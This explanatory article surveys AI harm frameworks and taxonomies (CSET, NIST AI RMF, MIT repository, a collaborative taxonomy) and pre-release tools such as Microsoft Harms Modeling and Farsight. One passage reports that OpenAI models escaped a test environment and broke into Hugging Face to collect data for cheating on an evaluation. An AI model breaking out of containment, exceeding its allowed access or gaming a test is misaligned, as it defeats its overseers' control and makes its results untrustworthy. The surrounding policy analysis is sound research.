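# Frameworks for diagnosing and mitigating harms from AI systems

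## What is an AI harm framework?

An AI harm framework is a set procedure for identifying, grading, assigning and reducing the harms that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may cause. In practice it is usually a document with definitions, a list of questions, a way to rank the answers and a place to record who decided what. Product teams work through one before they release a chatbot or a hiring tool. Regulators use them to inspect how banks and public offices use AI, and researchers use them to sort reports of past failures. Many such frameworks exist, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a public database of ways to reduce AI risk, draws on 47 of them.

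### The basic terms

A harm is a setback to a person, group, organisation or environment to which an AI system contributed. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives the example of the Dutch Tax Authority, which used a risk prediction system to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The system wrongly marked thousands of families as fraudsters. The authority ended their payments, and thousands of households fell into debt. Investigative journalists discovered the errors in 2018.

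Risk is a possible harm, described by its likelihood and severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk in nearly the same way in *Framing Risk* (2023), as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses the word slightly more broadly, to include cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of "AI". The order did not change existing legal definitions (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), so the new term matters mainly to people searching for documents.

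A mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, or repairs it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists more than 2,200 mitigations, from changes in how developers build systems to ways of helping society adapt. Deciding not to deploy a system is also a mitigation. The risk that remains after mitigation is called residual risk. Someone must decide whether to accept it, and often other people bear it. NIST observes that residual risk falls directly on end users and affected communities, and wants the system's provider to document it so that users know about it.

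That difference is the reason to distinguish four roles. The developer builds the model or product (EU law calls it the provider). The deployer uses it in its own work. A user operates the system or works with its output, and an affected person is anyone the system affects, whether or not they use it. In the Dutch case, the Tax Authority was the deployer, any official who worked from the system's results was a user, and the families were affected persons.

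One organisation can be both developer and deployer. When they are separate, NIST points out that the developer often has no information about how customers will use its system, while the deployer may not realise that its own use carries risks the developer never saw. The division of duties is still unsettled. After its May 2026 workshop on incidents, NIST included clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among its future work.

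### Deciding what counts: the CSET AI Harm Framework

Hoffmann and Frase set out the CSET AI Harm Framework in a paper they wrote at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The framework grew out of a year spent annotating about 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI going wrong. It is a diagnostic tool that analysts use to decide whether a reported event was an AI harm and to record the event so that others can compare it with their own records.

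Hoffmann and Frase require four components, all of which must be present:

1. an entity, meaning a person, place or thing, such as a group of people, a company or the natural environment;
2. a harm to that entity, either one that happened (a "harm event") or one that reasonably could have (a "harm issue");
3. an AI system;
4. a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

In the Dutch case, the entities are the families, who suffered two harms. The debt is what CSET calls a tangible harm, meaning that it is material and anyone can verify it. The other harm is intangible: the system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk and so disproportionately flagged immigrant families, which Hoffmann and Frase class as disparate treatment. The third component, the AI system, is the risk prediction system. It is linked to the harms because it produced the false accusations, without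 which the authority would have had no such ground for ending the payments. Officials also made decisions, but the link still holds because the AI need not be the sole cause. It is enough that the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.

This last test decides many cases. In 2017 an AI-powered driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall. Staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check, so Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised this one late. A harm can also meet the test when the system works as its developer intended, such as when someone uses it to make deepfake pornography of a real person.

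The definition of "AI system" is less firm. CSET leaves it to each analyst, and the choice can determine whether a case is included. For example, doctors in one American health system used a kidney-function formula that included a race multiplier and understated the risk to African-American patients. It probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. CSET's own work on the AI Incident Database leaves this case out because it excludes rule-based and statistical formulas, although the harm to patients is the same whether or not the formula counts as AI. An organisation that aims to prevent harm rather than study AI has good reason to choose a broader definition.

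Intangible harm causes a different kind of disagreement. During a 2020 match, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Hoffmann and Frase use this example to show that reasonable people may disagree about whether an incident caused annoyance or real distress. Their annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms, which is the main reason for recording tangible and intangible harms separately.

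CSET's 2023 paper also separates near-misses from other harm issues. Suppose a self-driving car fails to see a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near-miss. If the junction is empty, the failure is only a harm issue, because it put nobody in imminent danger but could plausibly hurt someone another day.

In a shorter article for policymakers, CSET stretches this into a scale with four levels:

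- *Occurred* harms have definitely happened.
- *Probable* harms involve a known weakness in a system already in use, with identifiable people or things exposed to it.
- *Implied* harms rest on indirect evidence. In a study from 2020, researchers trained a diagnostic model on commonly used X-ray datasets and found that it under-diagnosed some groups of patients. They did not test any system that hospitals were using, but such systems often learn from the same data.
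- *Speculative* harms depend on systems or capabilities that do not exist, so nobody is yet exposed. CSET's example is an American AI system that launches nuclear weapons by accident.

The scale measures how close a harm is to happening, not how severe it would be, so a speculative harm can be far worse than one that has occurred. A harm's position on the scale can also change. The X-ray problem moves from implied to probable once someone shows the same weakness in a tool in use at a hospital. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and the number of people a harm affects to later versions of the framework.

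### Deciding what to do: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

An organisation that can identify an AI harm still needs a procedure for preventing future ones. Most published procedures share six steps, though the names vary. The best-known American example, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), groups its work under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The six steps fit into this framework as follows.

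| Common step | NIST function | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use | Map | Writes down the purpose, setting, users and limits of the system |
| Find harms | Map | Lists effects on individuals, groups, organisations and society |
| Grade them | Map, Measure | Estimates likelihood and magnitude, then tests |
| Assign them | Govern | Names the people responsible and trains them |
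| Mitigate | Manage | Chooses a response and records the residual risk |
| Monitor | Govern, Measure | Tracks the system in use and reviews the process itself |

The Govern function covers arrangements that apply across an organisation. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, documents roles, and makes its executives responsible for decisions about risk. It also prepares for failures in data or AI bought from others, and has a procedure for retiring systems safely. The other three functions apply to particular systems, within these arrangements.

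Map comes first for most systems. The team documents what the system is for, who will use it, which laws and norms apply, and the limits of the system's knowledge. It then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each effect, good or bad, from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and the views of people outside the team. A record like CSET's is useful here because an office that plans to score benefit claims can look up what happened in the Netherlands. By the end of Map, the team should know enough to make a first "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system at all. Stopping is easier at this point because nobody depends on the system yet.

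Under Measure, the team chooses tests and metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risk it cannot or will not measure. The team tests the system before deployment, in conditions similar to real use, and regularly afterwards. NIST lists qualities to evaluate, including reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness, and wants people who did not build the system to help assess it. A fairness test for a benefits system might compare how often the system wrongly flags families with and without a second nationality.

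Measurement is probably the weakest part technically. NIST concedes that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, that people can game the metrics, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. A risk that nobody can measure may still be large. NIST has since released a draft to help organisations build evaluations that suit their own aims. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes the draft, which came out in August 2026 and sets out a four-stage procedure.

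Under the Manage function, an organisation prioritises risks, responds to them and recovers from them, according to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary on a reference site for software architects. NIST mentions responses such as recalibrating the system, reducing its impact and removing it from use. The benefits office might drop nationality as a risk factor, or scrap the system. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, NIST advises the organisation to halt development and deployment safely until it can manage the risk.

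NIST wrote the framework for voluntary use. Some governments impose legal duties before anyone uses AI on people, but those duties come from other rules. NIST states that the framework's listed actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order, and organisations may select only some of them. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it "follows the NIST framework" unless the company also says which parts it applied and to which systems.

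A deeper gap is that the framework sets no standard for how much risk is too much. NIST lets each organisation set its own "risk tolerance", meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, within whatever the law and its sector require. Two companies could follow the framework, map and measure the same product with equal care, and still reach opposite decisions about whether to release it. NIST rightly argues that acceptable risk depends heavily on context, and a single threshold for a spam filter and a parole tool would make little sense. But this leaves the decision to an organisation that may profit from the system and seldom suffers the harm. NIST itself warns that the framework alone will not create the right incentives.

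### The generative AI profile and the framework's current status

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies or settings through add-on documents called profiles. It released one for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, on 26 July 2024, according to its main page on the *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile kept the four functions and added twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, with suggested actions for each. These risks include "confabulation", where a model confidently produces false statements, and easier access to information about chemical or biological weapons. NIST planned to add more risks and actions as evidence came in, according to the text of the profile reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. A further profile, for critical infrastructure, was at the concept note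 stage in April 2026.

The framework is still at version 1.0, which NIST published on 26 January 2023 after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. NIST has not published a version 2.0, although several websites report that it has. Its pages carried a notice in mid-2026 that a revision was in progress, and its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. The revision follows the White House's instruction, in a July 2025 plan, that NIST delete certain topics. Some of the framework's users are evidently nervous about the outcome. In February 2026 the software trade group BSA published a *Multi-Industry Letter to Commerce on Preserving the NIST AI RMF* (2026), which called the framework a key mechanism for AI adoption.

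The matching international standard is ISO/IEC 42005, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2025. It is narrower than NIST's framework because it gives guidance only on the impact assessment, a documented study of whom a system may affect and how, so it overlaps most with that framework's Map function. An organisation describes the system, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, then sets out the likely benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society. Like the NIST framework, the standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding.

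### Who the frameworks are for

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42005 suit an organisation examining its own system, such as a product team deciding whether to release, change or drop a product. A public body may also examine systems it runs, but it may have to judge systems run by others too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, wrote a framework to help its examiners do the latter. OCC (2026) covers what an examiner should look at in a bank's use of AI, from a system's permitted purpose to the bank's outside vendors and internal audits, and includes a sample method for sorting systems into risk tiers. Frameworks for users and affected people usually start after something has gone wrong. They are meant to help a person recognise the harm, keep evidence of it and find out who is accountable for it, often without access to the system or knowledge of how it works.

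## Which harms do the frameworks name, and which do they miss?

A harm taxonomy is an organized list of kinds of harm. Product teams use one as a checklist to consider whether their system could cause each harm, and analysts use one to label the harms in incident reports. The choice of taxonomy matters because people tend to look for the harms it lists.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) describes a paradox in using lists of harms. A list lets a team work more systematically than if it relied on the harms its members happen to think of, but the team may stop imagining harms that aren't listed. The paper takes this point from older research on classification and did not test it on product teams, so it is plausible but not a measured effect. An engineer who has never heard of stalking through a car's app is unlikely to check for it unprompted,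 but an engineer with 20 items to tick may stop looking once they are all ticked.

### Three taxonomies and their makers

Shelby and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wrote for practitioners who know little about harms. They collected 172 papers and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and recorded every harm described there. They then grouped the harms, repeating the exercise three times, and arrived at five themes with 20 categories between them:

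- *Representational harms* (six categories) come from the way a system portrays social groups. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women.
- *Allocative harms* (two categories) are losses of opportunity or money, such as a ranking tool that puts men's résumés above women's.
- *Quality-of-service harms* (three categories) arise when a system works worse for some groups. One study of speech recognition found word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. People whom the software misunderstands have to change how they talk.
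- *Interpersonal harms* (four categories) include loss of control, violations of privacy, damage to health and violence that technology makes easier.
- *Societal harms* (five categories) affect information, culture, politics, the economy and the environment.

The list is limited by its sources, which are mainly academic, in English and Western in outlook. It leaves out most of what community campaigners have documented. Shelby and colleagues also warn against treating it as complete or using it to add up how harmful a system is overall.

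The MIT AI Risk Repository is much larger, with 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). The researchers built it because people who discuss AI risk use the same word for different problems and several words for the same problem. The intended users are mostly professionals, including developers, auditors, researchers and regulators.

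Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) developed the method for the first version of *The AI Risk Repository*. They searched the literature systematically, asked experts what they had missed, and extracted 777 risks from 43 documents. They then took the existing classification that best fitted these risks and amended it until every risk had a place. The repository has two taxonomies because some sources sorted risks by cause, with headings such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others used narrower headings such as "Noisy Training Data", and neither kind mapped onto the other.

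The *causal taxonomy* asks three questions about each risk. Did a human or an AI system cause it? Was the outcome intended? Did it arise before or after deployment? Each question also has an "other" option for unclear cases. The *domain taxonomy* sorts the same risks by subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it now has 24 subdomains under seven domains:

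1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental risks
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The repository is most useful for checking other lists. In 2024 the average framework in it mentioned about a third of the 23 subdomains it had then, and the broadest mentioned 16. Some of those frameworks were deliberately narrow, but a company that adopts one unchanged will probably leave many risks unexamined. Neil Thompson, one of the repository's researchers, told ITPro (*MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*) that the team would use its "comprehensive checklist" to notice when everyone focuses on one risk and overlooks others of similar importance. Odd judgements in the repository's own coding may go unnoticed, however, because a single researcher has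 both extracted and classified the risks since the second version, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024).

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) was designed for journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens as well as experts. The other two taxonomies were not written for the people harmed by AI systems. More than 25 volunteers from several countries and professions answered an open call and met at least every two weeks from June 2023. They took no money from companies or governments. They worked from over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of news, legal and research reports about AI and automation. They also surveyed about 50 of the repository's users.

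Their taxonomy has nine harm types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. It divides these into 69 specific harms, each with a short definition. An annotator can attach several harms to one incident and marks each as "actual" or "potential", depending on what the published reports support.

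The volunteers tested their definitions by making more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents over nine rounds in early 2024. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly, to find definitions that people read differently, and they rewrote those. This is better than publishing an untested list. But it leaves a serious gap for a taxonomy meant for the public, because the testers had written the definitions and, as Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge, nobody outside the group had tried them.

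### One case under all three

The Dutch childcare benefits case is convenient to sort because its main facts are well known and the families never used the system. The table follows the published definitions, though another analyst could defend some different choices.

| What happened | Shelby taxonomy | MIT domain taxonomy | Collaborative taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority ended families' payments | Allocative: opportunity loss | No category of its own | Human rights and civil liberties: benefits or entitlements loss |
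| Families fell into debt | Allocative: economic loss | No category of its own | Financial and business: financial or earnings loss |
| The system treated a second nationality as a sign of risk | Representational: demeaning social groups | Discrimination and toxicity: unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Human rights and civil liberties: discrimination |
| The system's predictions were often wrong | No category of its own | AI system safety, failures and limitations: lack of capability or robustness | No category of its own |

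The MIT domains cover the system's fault but not the lost money, which an analyst would have to record as a consequence of discrimination or error. The other taxonomies have categories for the money but none for a simple malfunction. An auditor using the MIT list would therefore probably begin by testing the model, whereas a campaigner using the collaborative list would begin with the payments the state owed.

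The higher error rate for immigrant families is harder to classify. It fits MIT's subdomain for unequal performance across groups. It also resembles a quality-of-service harm, but Shelby and colleagues mostly use that term for people who deal directly with a system that works badly for them, and these families dealt with a tax office.

Analysts could also disagree about how to classify the case under MIT's causal taxonomy. One who focuses on the false predictions would record an AI system as the cause, after deployment, while one who focuses on the decision to let nationality count would record a human cause, before deployment. Both classifications are reasonable, but the choice between them affects where blame falls.

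### Harms that build up, and harms to bystanders

All three taxonomies include job loss in some form. Shelby and colleagues list technological unemployment under socio-economic harms, the MIT AI Risk Initiative has a subdomain for inequality and declining job quality, and Abercrombie and colleagues define job loss as the replacement or displacement of human jobs by technology. Assessments can still miss it because they usually cover one product or one incident. Suppose 500 firms buy the same scheduling software and each then leaves two vacancies unfilled. There are now 1,000 fewer jobs, but nobody was laid off, and an assessment at any single firm would show a trivial effect.

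Incident records have the same gap. The severity scale in MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates individual incidents, so the scale does not capture harms such as labour displacement, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges. Shelby and colleagues note more generally that societal harms are often indirect and need not come from any single incident or faulty system. Adding an item to a product team's checklist will do little to address this gap, because someone has to collect data across an industry or region, and a product team seldom has that data.

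Assessors also overlook people who never use a system, in this case because many categories assume that the person harmed is a user. MIT's human-computer interaction domain, for instance, covers people who rely too heavily on AI or hand decisions over to it. The collaborative taxonomy covers non-users better, with entries for water shortages near data centres, electronic waste, and the exploitation of underpaid workers who help to develop AI systems.

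Shelby and colleagues observe that lists organised around technical failures often give limited help in anticipating who or what gets hurt. A simple precaution is to write the affected groups beside every entry, starting with those who are not customers.

Few people have written about some other harms. Slattery and colleagues found in 2024 that 76% of their source documents covered system safety and failures, but only 12% covered pollution of the information ecosystem and 2% the welfare of AI systems. A harm that few documents cover may still be common or serious. The collaborative taxonomy is based on published reports, so it also probably misses harms that no journalist, court or researcher noticed.

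### The order to revise the NIST framework

Governments can change a framework's list of harms for political reasons. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan justified the removals by saying that developers should build AI with free speech in mind, that federal policy should not interfere with this, and that AI the government buys should reflect truth instead of a social agenda.

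The part about misinformation reflects a real concern. Someone has to decide which statements are false, and companies may feel pressure to suppress lawful opinions when a federal agency lists misinformation as a risk. That argument is much weaker for climate change, because a data centre's electricity use is a physical quantity and recording it doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

The main objection to the order is that deleting a term does not reduce the harm it refers to. Misinformation and environmental damage appear in all three taxonomies above, whose makers worked from different evidence. Diversity, equity and inclusion refers to a set of policies, so it has no exact counterpart in the taxonomies, but the nearest harm is discrimination, which the Dutch families suffered. Companies may still check for all of these harms, but some will not if they look only for what is on the list. In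 *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object more broadly that policymakers describe AI risk in euphemistic and sometimes openly partisan terms.

It is unclear how much will change. The order covers three subjects, but the framework's summary also refers to "inequitable" outcomes and to sustainability. NIST could read the instruction narrowly, which would remove a few phrases, or broadly, which could remove the prompts that lead a team to compare error rates between groups.

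### Is risk a property of the model?

Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, argue that much discussion of AI risk treats it as an objective property of the model, which experts can name, measure and reduce with safeguards. Yet people choose what to name and measure, usually for a purpose. A company's taxonomy, such as Anthropic's with its five dimensions of harm, helps the company set priorities and meet regulations. When people see risk as part of the model, responsibility for it passes to the laboratories and the specialists who test their systems. People's rights, accountability for harm and redress for the injured then receive less attention.

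They illustrate this with an incident from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to collect data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope, although it listed several human decisions about design and configuration that had contributed to the incident. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed in May that an agent from the experiment was on the internet. An account centred on the model is likely to overlook that the organisation had this warning.

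The MIT figures partly support the critique. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source had presented it, and in 2024 the sources attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. But 73% of the source documents covered socioeconomic or environmental harms, and 71% covered discrimination or toxic content. So most frameworks do name harms to people, but these figures don't show whether they say who should repair those harms.

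The best reply to Domino and Weedon is that engineers can test technical categories, while no comparable test exists for loss of dignity. If speech recognition works worse for some groups, a team can compare error rates and see whether its next version narrows the gap. Shelby and colleagues note that an engineer may want a category specific enough to build into an evaluation dataset. Testers can also mount many kinds of attack on AI systems and record what happens. NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy on 9 November that sorts these attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that the agency also has a new platform for grading models' performance in select areas.

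That reply is convincing for faults that show up in a model's output. In the Netherlands, a fairness test could have exposed the problem before journalists did, but it would not have restored any payments. Remedies can be checked too, by measuring how many families learned why their payments had stopped, how long their appeals took and how much money they got back. But a team working from a taxonomy may never think to measure these things, because only the collaborative taxonomy, of the three compared here, has a separate category for loss of due process.

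## How does a product team find harms before release?

A team with a list of harms still has to work out which ones its product could cause, and to whom. Before release there are no incidents involving the product to study, so the team has to imagine it in use and write down what could go wrong. Microsoft's Harms Modeling is one of the best-known procedures for this. Since 2023, researchers have also built tools that use a language model to suggest harms, and have tested several of these tools with people who build AI products.

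### Harms Modeling, step by step

The exercise in Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* has four steps: state the product's purpose, describe its uses, list the people it could affect, and ask how it could harm each of them. One person can do it, but Microsoft prefers a group that includes developers, data scientists, designers and managers. Suppose such a group is planning a chatbot that tutors children aged 9 to 12 in mathematics.

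The group first writes down which problem the product solves and for whom. For the tutor, the problem is that children who get stuck on homework in the evening often have nobody to ask. The group then describes each use, including where it happens and who else is there. A child might use the tutor alone in a bedroom, in a lesson with a teacher nearby, or in a hurry on the morning of a test. These uses need separate entries because an adult is likely to notice a bad explanation only in the lesson.

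The team then identifies the stakeholders, meaning everyone with something to gain or lose. Direct stakeholders use the product, and indirect ones are affected without using it. Microsoft also includes the project's sponsors and builders, and lists marginalised groups separately so that nobody forgets them. Children are one of those groups, so all of the tutor's intended users belong to it. For each stakeholder, the team asks what they value, how they should benefit, and how the technology could hurt them. The answers for the tutor might begin like this.

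| Stakeholder | What they value | How they should benefit | How the tutor could hurt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil who uses it | Understanding the lesson without looking foolish | Patient help at any hour | Learns a wrong method, or stops trying without a hint |
| Pupil still learning the language of the lessons | Keeping up with the class | Explanations in simpler words | Gets explanations that are harder to follow than the textbook |
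| Teacher | Knowing what each pupil can do | Fewer repeated explanations | Marks perfect homework and misses who is struggling |
| Parent | The child's progress and safety | Less conflict over homework | Finds that the company has stored private things the child typed |
| Classmate with no device at home | Keeping up with the class | None, unless the school provides access | Falls behind when lessons start to assume the tutor |

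The last three rows concern people who may never open the app.

Microsoft then offers four sentence patterns for turning these worries into statements that a developer can act on. Each covers a different route to harm:

- *Intended use:* if pupils use the hint button for homework, then those who press it at once could lose the practice they need.
- *Unintended use:* if a pupil tries to use the tutor to talk about trouble at home, then the pupil could get poor advice while no adult hears of the problem.
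- *System error:* if the tutor fails to explain fractions properly, then pupils could learn a wrong rule and carry it into later years.
- *Misuse:* an adult looking for children to contact could use a shared-chat feature to reach them.

The pattern for intended use is the most valuable of these because it makes the team look for harm from a product that works as planned. Software testing would not find the problem with the hint button, because the button works as designed.

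A team that runs out of ideas can turn to Microsoft's *Types of harm*, a catalogue of harms with a prompting question and an example for each. Some entries apply to the tutor almost directly, such as the one about people who rely on a chatbot for mental health counselling instead of a trained professional. For others, the team has to work out the connection. The entry on lost skills uses the example of airline pilots who have learned to rely only on their instruments, and the team has to recognise that a child with unlimited hints is in a similar position.

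The team finishes by rating the harms for severity, scale, probability and frequency to decide where to concentrate. Microsoft then advises it to go back to the stakeholders who might be harmed and learn more from them. This step matters even when time is short, because until then the team is largely guessing. For example, five engineers without children could fill in the whole table above without knowing how a ten-year-old behaves when a machine says an answer is wrong.

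### Getting a language model to suggest harms

Several research groups have tried to make it easier to anticipate harms by having a language model produce a first list. An early example is AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues introduced in 2023. The user describes a situation where someone might deploy an AI system. A language model then generates the stakeholders and writes short stories about how the system's failures could hurt each of them. AHA! dealt with classifiers, which sort things into categories, and its makers evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers.

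*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to people who build applications by writing prompts, the instructions that a language model follows. Many of these builders have no training in AI or its harms. The researchers first interviewed ten of them. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about harm while writing a prompt. One software engineer said they used compliance checklists only when forced to. The researchers therefore put Farsight inside the program where people write prompts, instead of in a separate document that they would have to open.

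Farsight has three parts, each of which demands more of the user than the one before.

The *alert symbol* sits above the prompt and updates each time the user runs the prompt. Farsight converts the prompt and more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It then measures how close the prompt is to each report and sorts the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant. The symbol displays the number of reports in the two relevant groups. It measures resemblance, and Wang and colleagues offer it only as a stand-in for risk. It could flag a harmless prompt on a heavily reported subject, and it would miss a dangerous idea that nobody has tried.

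Clicking the symbol opens the *awareness sidebar*, which lists the headlines of up to 30 related incidents, most closely related first, with links to the articles. Below the headlines, a language model suggests ways people might use the application, each with one possible harm. It sorts these into intended uses, high-stakes uses (in medicine, finance or law, for example) and misuses.

Farsight's *harm envisioner* opens from the sidebar and draws a tree. The root is a one-sentence summary of the prompt, which the user checks and corrects. Clicking the root generates possible uses, clicking a use generates its stakeholders, and clicking a stakeholder generates harms to that person. These are roughly the steps of Harms Modeling, but Farsight drafts the entries. The user can edit or delete any entry, generate new ones beneath it, add harms that the model missed and rate their severity. Farsight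 also labels each harm with one of the five themes from Shelby and colleagues, and it leaves a few empty boxes with questions such as "increased labor?" to prompt further ideas.

### The Farsight experiment

Wang and colleagues tested this on 42 people at one large technology company, half of them software engineers. Each person worked alone on three tasks. First, they spent ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to examine a classifier for toxic language with one of three aids. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used Farsight Lite, which leaves out the tree, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's method with the Shelby taxonomy. Finally, everyone spent ten minutes listing the harms of an article summariser, again without help. The difference between the first and last lists shows what people learned from the aid.

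People found an average of 2.42 more harms on their own after using Farsight than they had at the start. The average rose by 3.00 after Farsight Lite and fell by 0.14 after the written guide. The researchers suspect that the guide tired some people out.

The result suggests that giving developers a long document may not be enough to change how they think. It is weaker evidence against Harms Modeling, because Microsoft designed that mainly as a group discussion and the participants spent 25 minutes reading it alone. The tree does not seem to explain the gain either, since the version without it did at least as well, but it may have affected what people thought about. Before the tasks with help, most participants started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started from the product's users, and those who had used the full Farsight shifted most noticeably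 towards people outside the product and harms that lead to further harms.

To check whether the extra harms were worth knowing about, seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the 989 harms from the whole study for likelihood and severity. Three raters scored each harm without knowing which aid had helped people find it. The average scores did not change significantly with any of the three aids, so people seem to have found more harms that were about as likely and severe on average.

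But the raters barely agreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Suppose two raters each call half of all harms "likely". They would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 57%, kappa is 0.07 divided by 0.50, or 0.14. The Farsight raters averaged 0.14 for likelihood, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close scores on a four-point scale, and 0.09 for severity. When one participant suggested that a bad summary might damage a journalist's reputation, the three raters scored the severity of that harm as 1, 3 and 4.

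The ratings are so noisy that the average might have stayed the same even if Farsight had made people noticeably better or worse at identifying harms. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the raters' different backgrounds, and would like ratings from people whom the application could affect. That seems right for severity, since a journalist knows how harmful a damaged reputation can be. Likelihood is more a matter of fact, and the raters may have disagreed about it because they had too little information.

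Twenty-eight of the participants then examined a mathematics tutor with a different aid from their first. Across both aided tasks, they listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the written guide, but this count included harms that the model wrote and participants only accepted. One good suggestion for the tutor was that pupils without the app might feel left behind, although a few participants refused to count an effect on non-users as a harm. Another was that scammers might use the tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims, which some people found useful and others absurd. The related incidents were mostly about chatbots that make things up, and people complained that these had little to do with mathematics.

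Several participants also disliked learning about harms they did not know how to prevent. One felt anxious and disappointed, and another feared that the tool would exhaust people's limited empathy. Farsight offered no remedies during the study, though the researchers later added links to safety resources.

### Newer tools and trials

The participants in the Farsight study were volunteers, who are probably more willing than most people to think about harm. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people who were less willing. They spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that already had responsible AI templates, training and a governance team, and found that its data scientists mostly ignored these resources. One skipped the fairness questions in a form, and another team filled in its assessment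 afterwards to satisfy clients.

The researchers concluded that these people needed a reason to care more than they needed another form, and built a tool that writes "sticky stories" about a user's own product. In one, a maintenance model learns that a building's accessible lift gets little use and keeps postponing its repairs, until the only employee who needs it is trapped inside for hours. To produce these stories, the tool has a language model list both obvious and unexpected stakeholders. It then rejects typical plots, makes the remaining ones more concrete, and keeps the two most severe.

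In the trial, 29 practitioners looked for fairness harms in their own projects, first without stories and then with either two sticky stories or two plain ones. With plain stories, the average time on the task rose from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes, and people added an average of 0.31 new categories of harm. With sticky stories, the time rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes, and people added an average of 1.38 new categories. One participant, who worked on code generation, first said that responsible AI had nothing to do with that field, but conceded by the end that a model might serve programmers badly if they don't work in English.

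The comparison between the two kinds of story is fairly convincing, because Nahar and colleagues assigned them at random and the difference is large. But extra minutes are a doubtful sign of quality, since people also slow down when confused. In a separate check, 89% of the sticky stories were relevant to the product, against 98% of the plain ones. A tool that always picks the most dramatic outcome could also leave a team worrying about trapped employees while it misses a dull, common harm. Sticky stories are therefore better for getting a reluctant team started than for setting its priorities.

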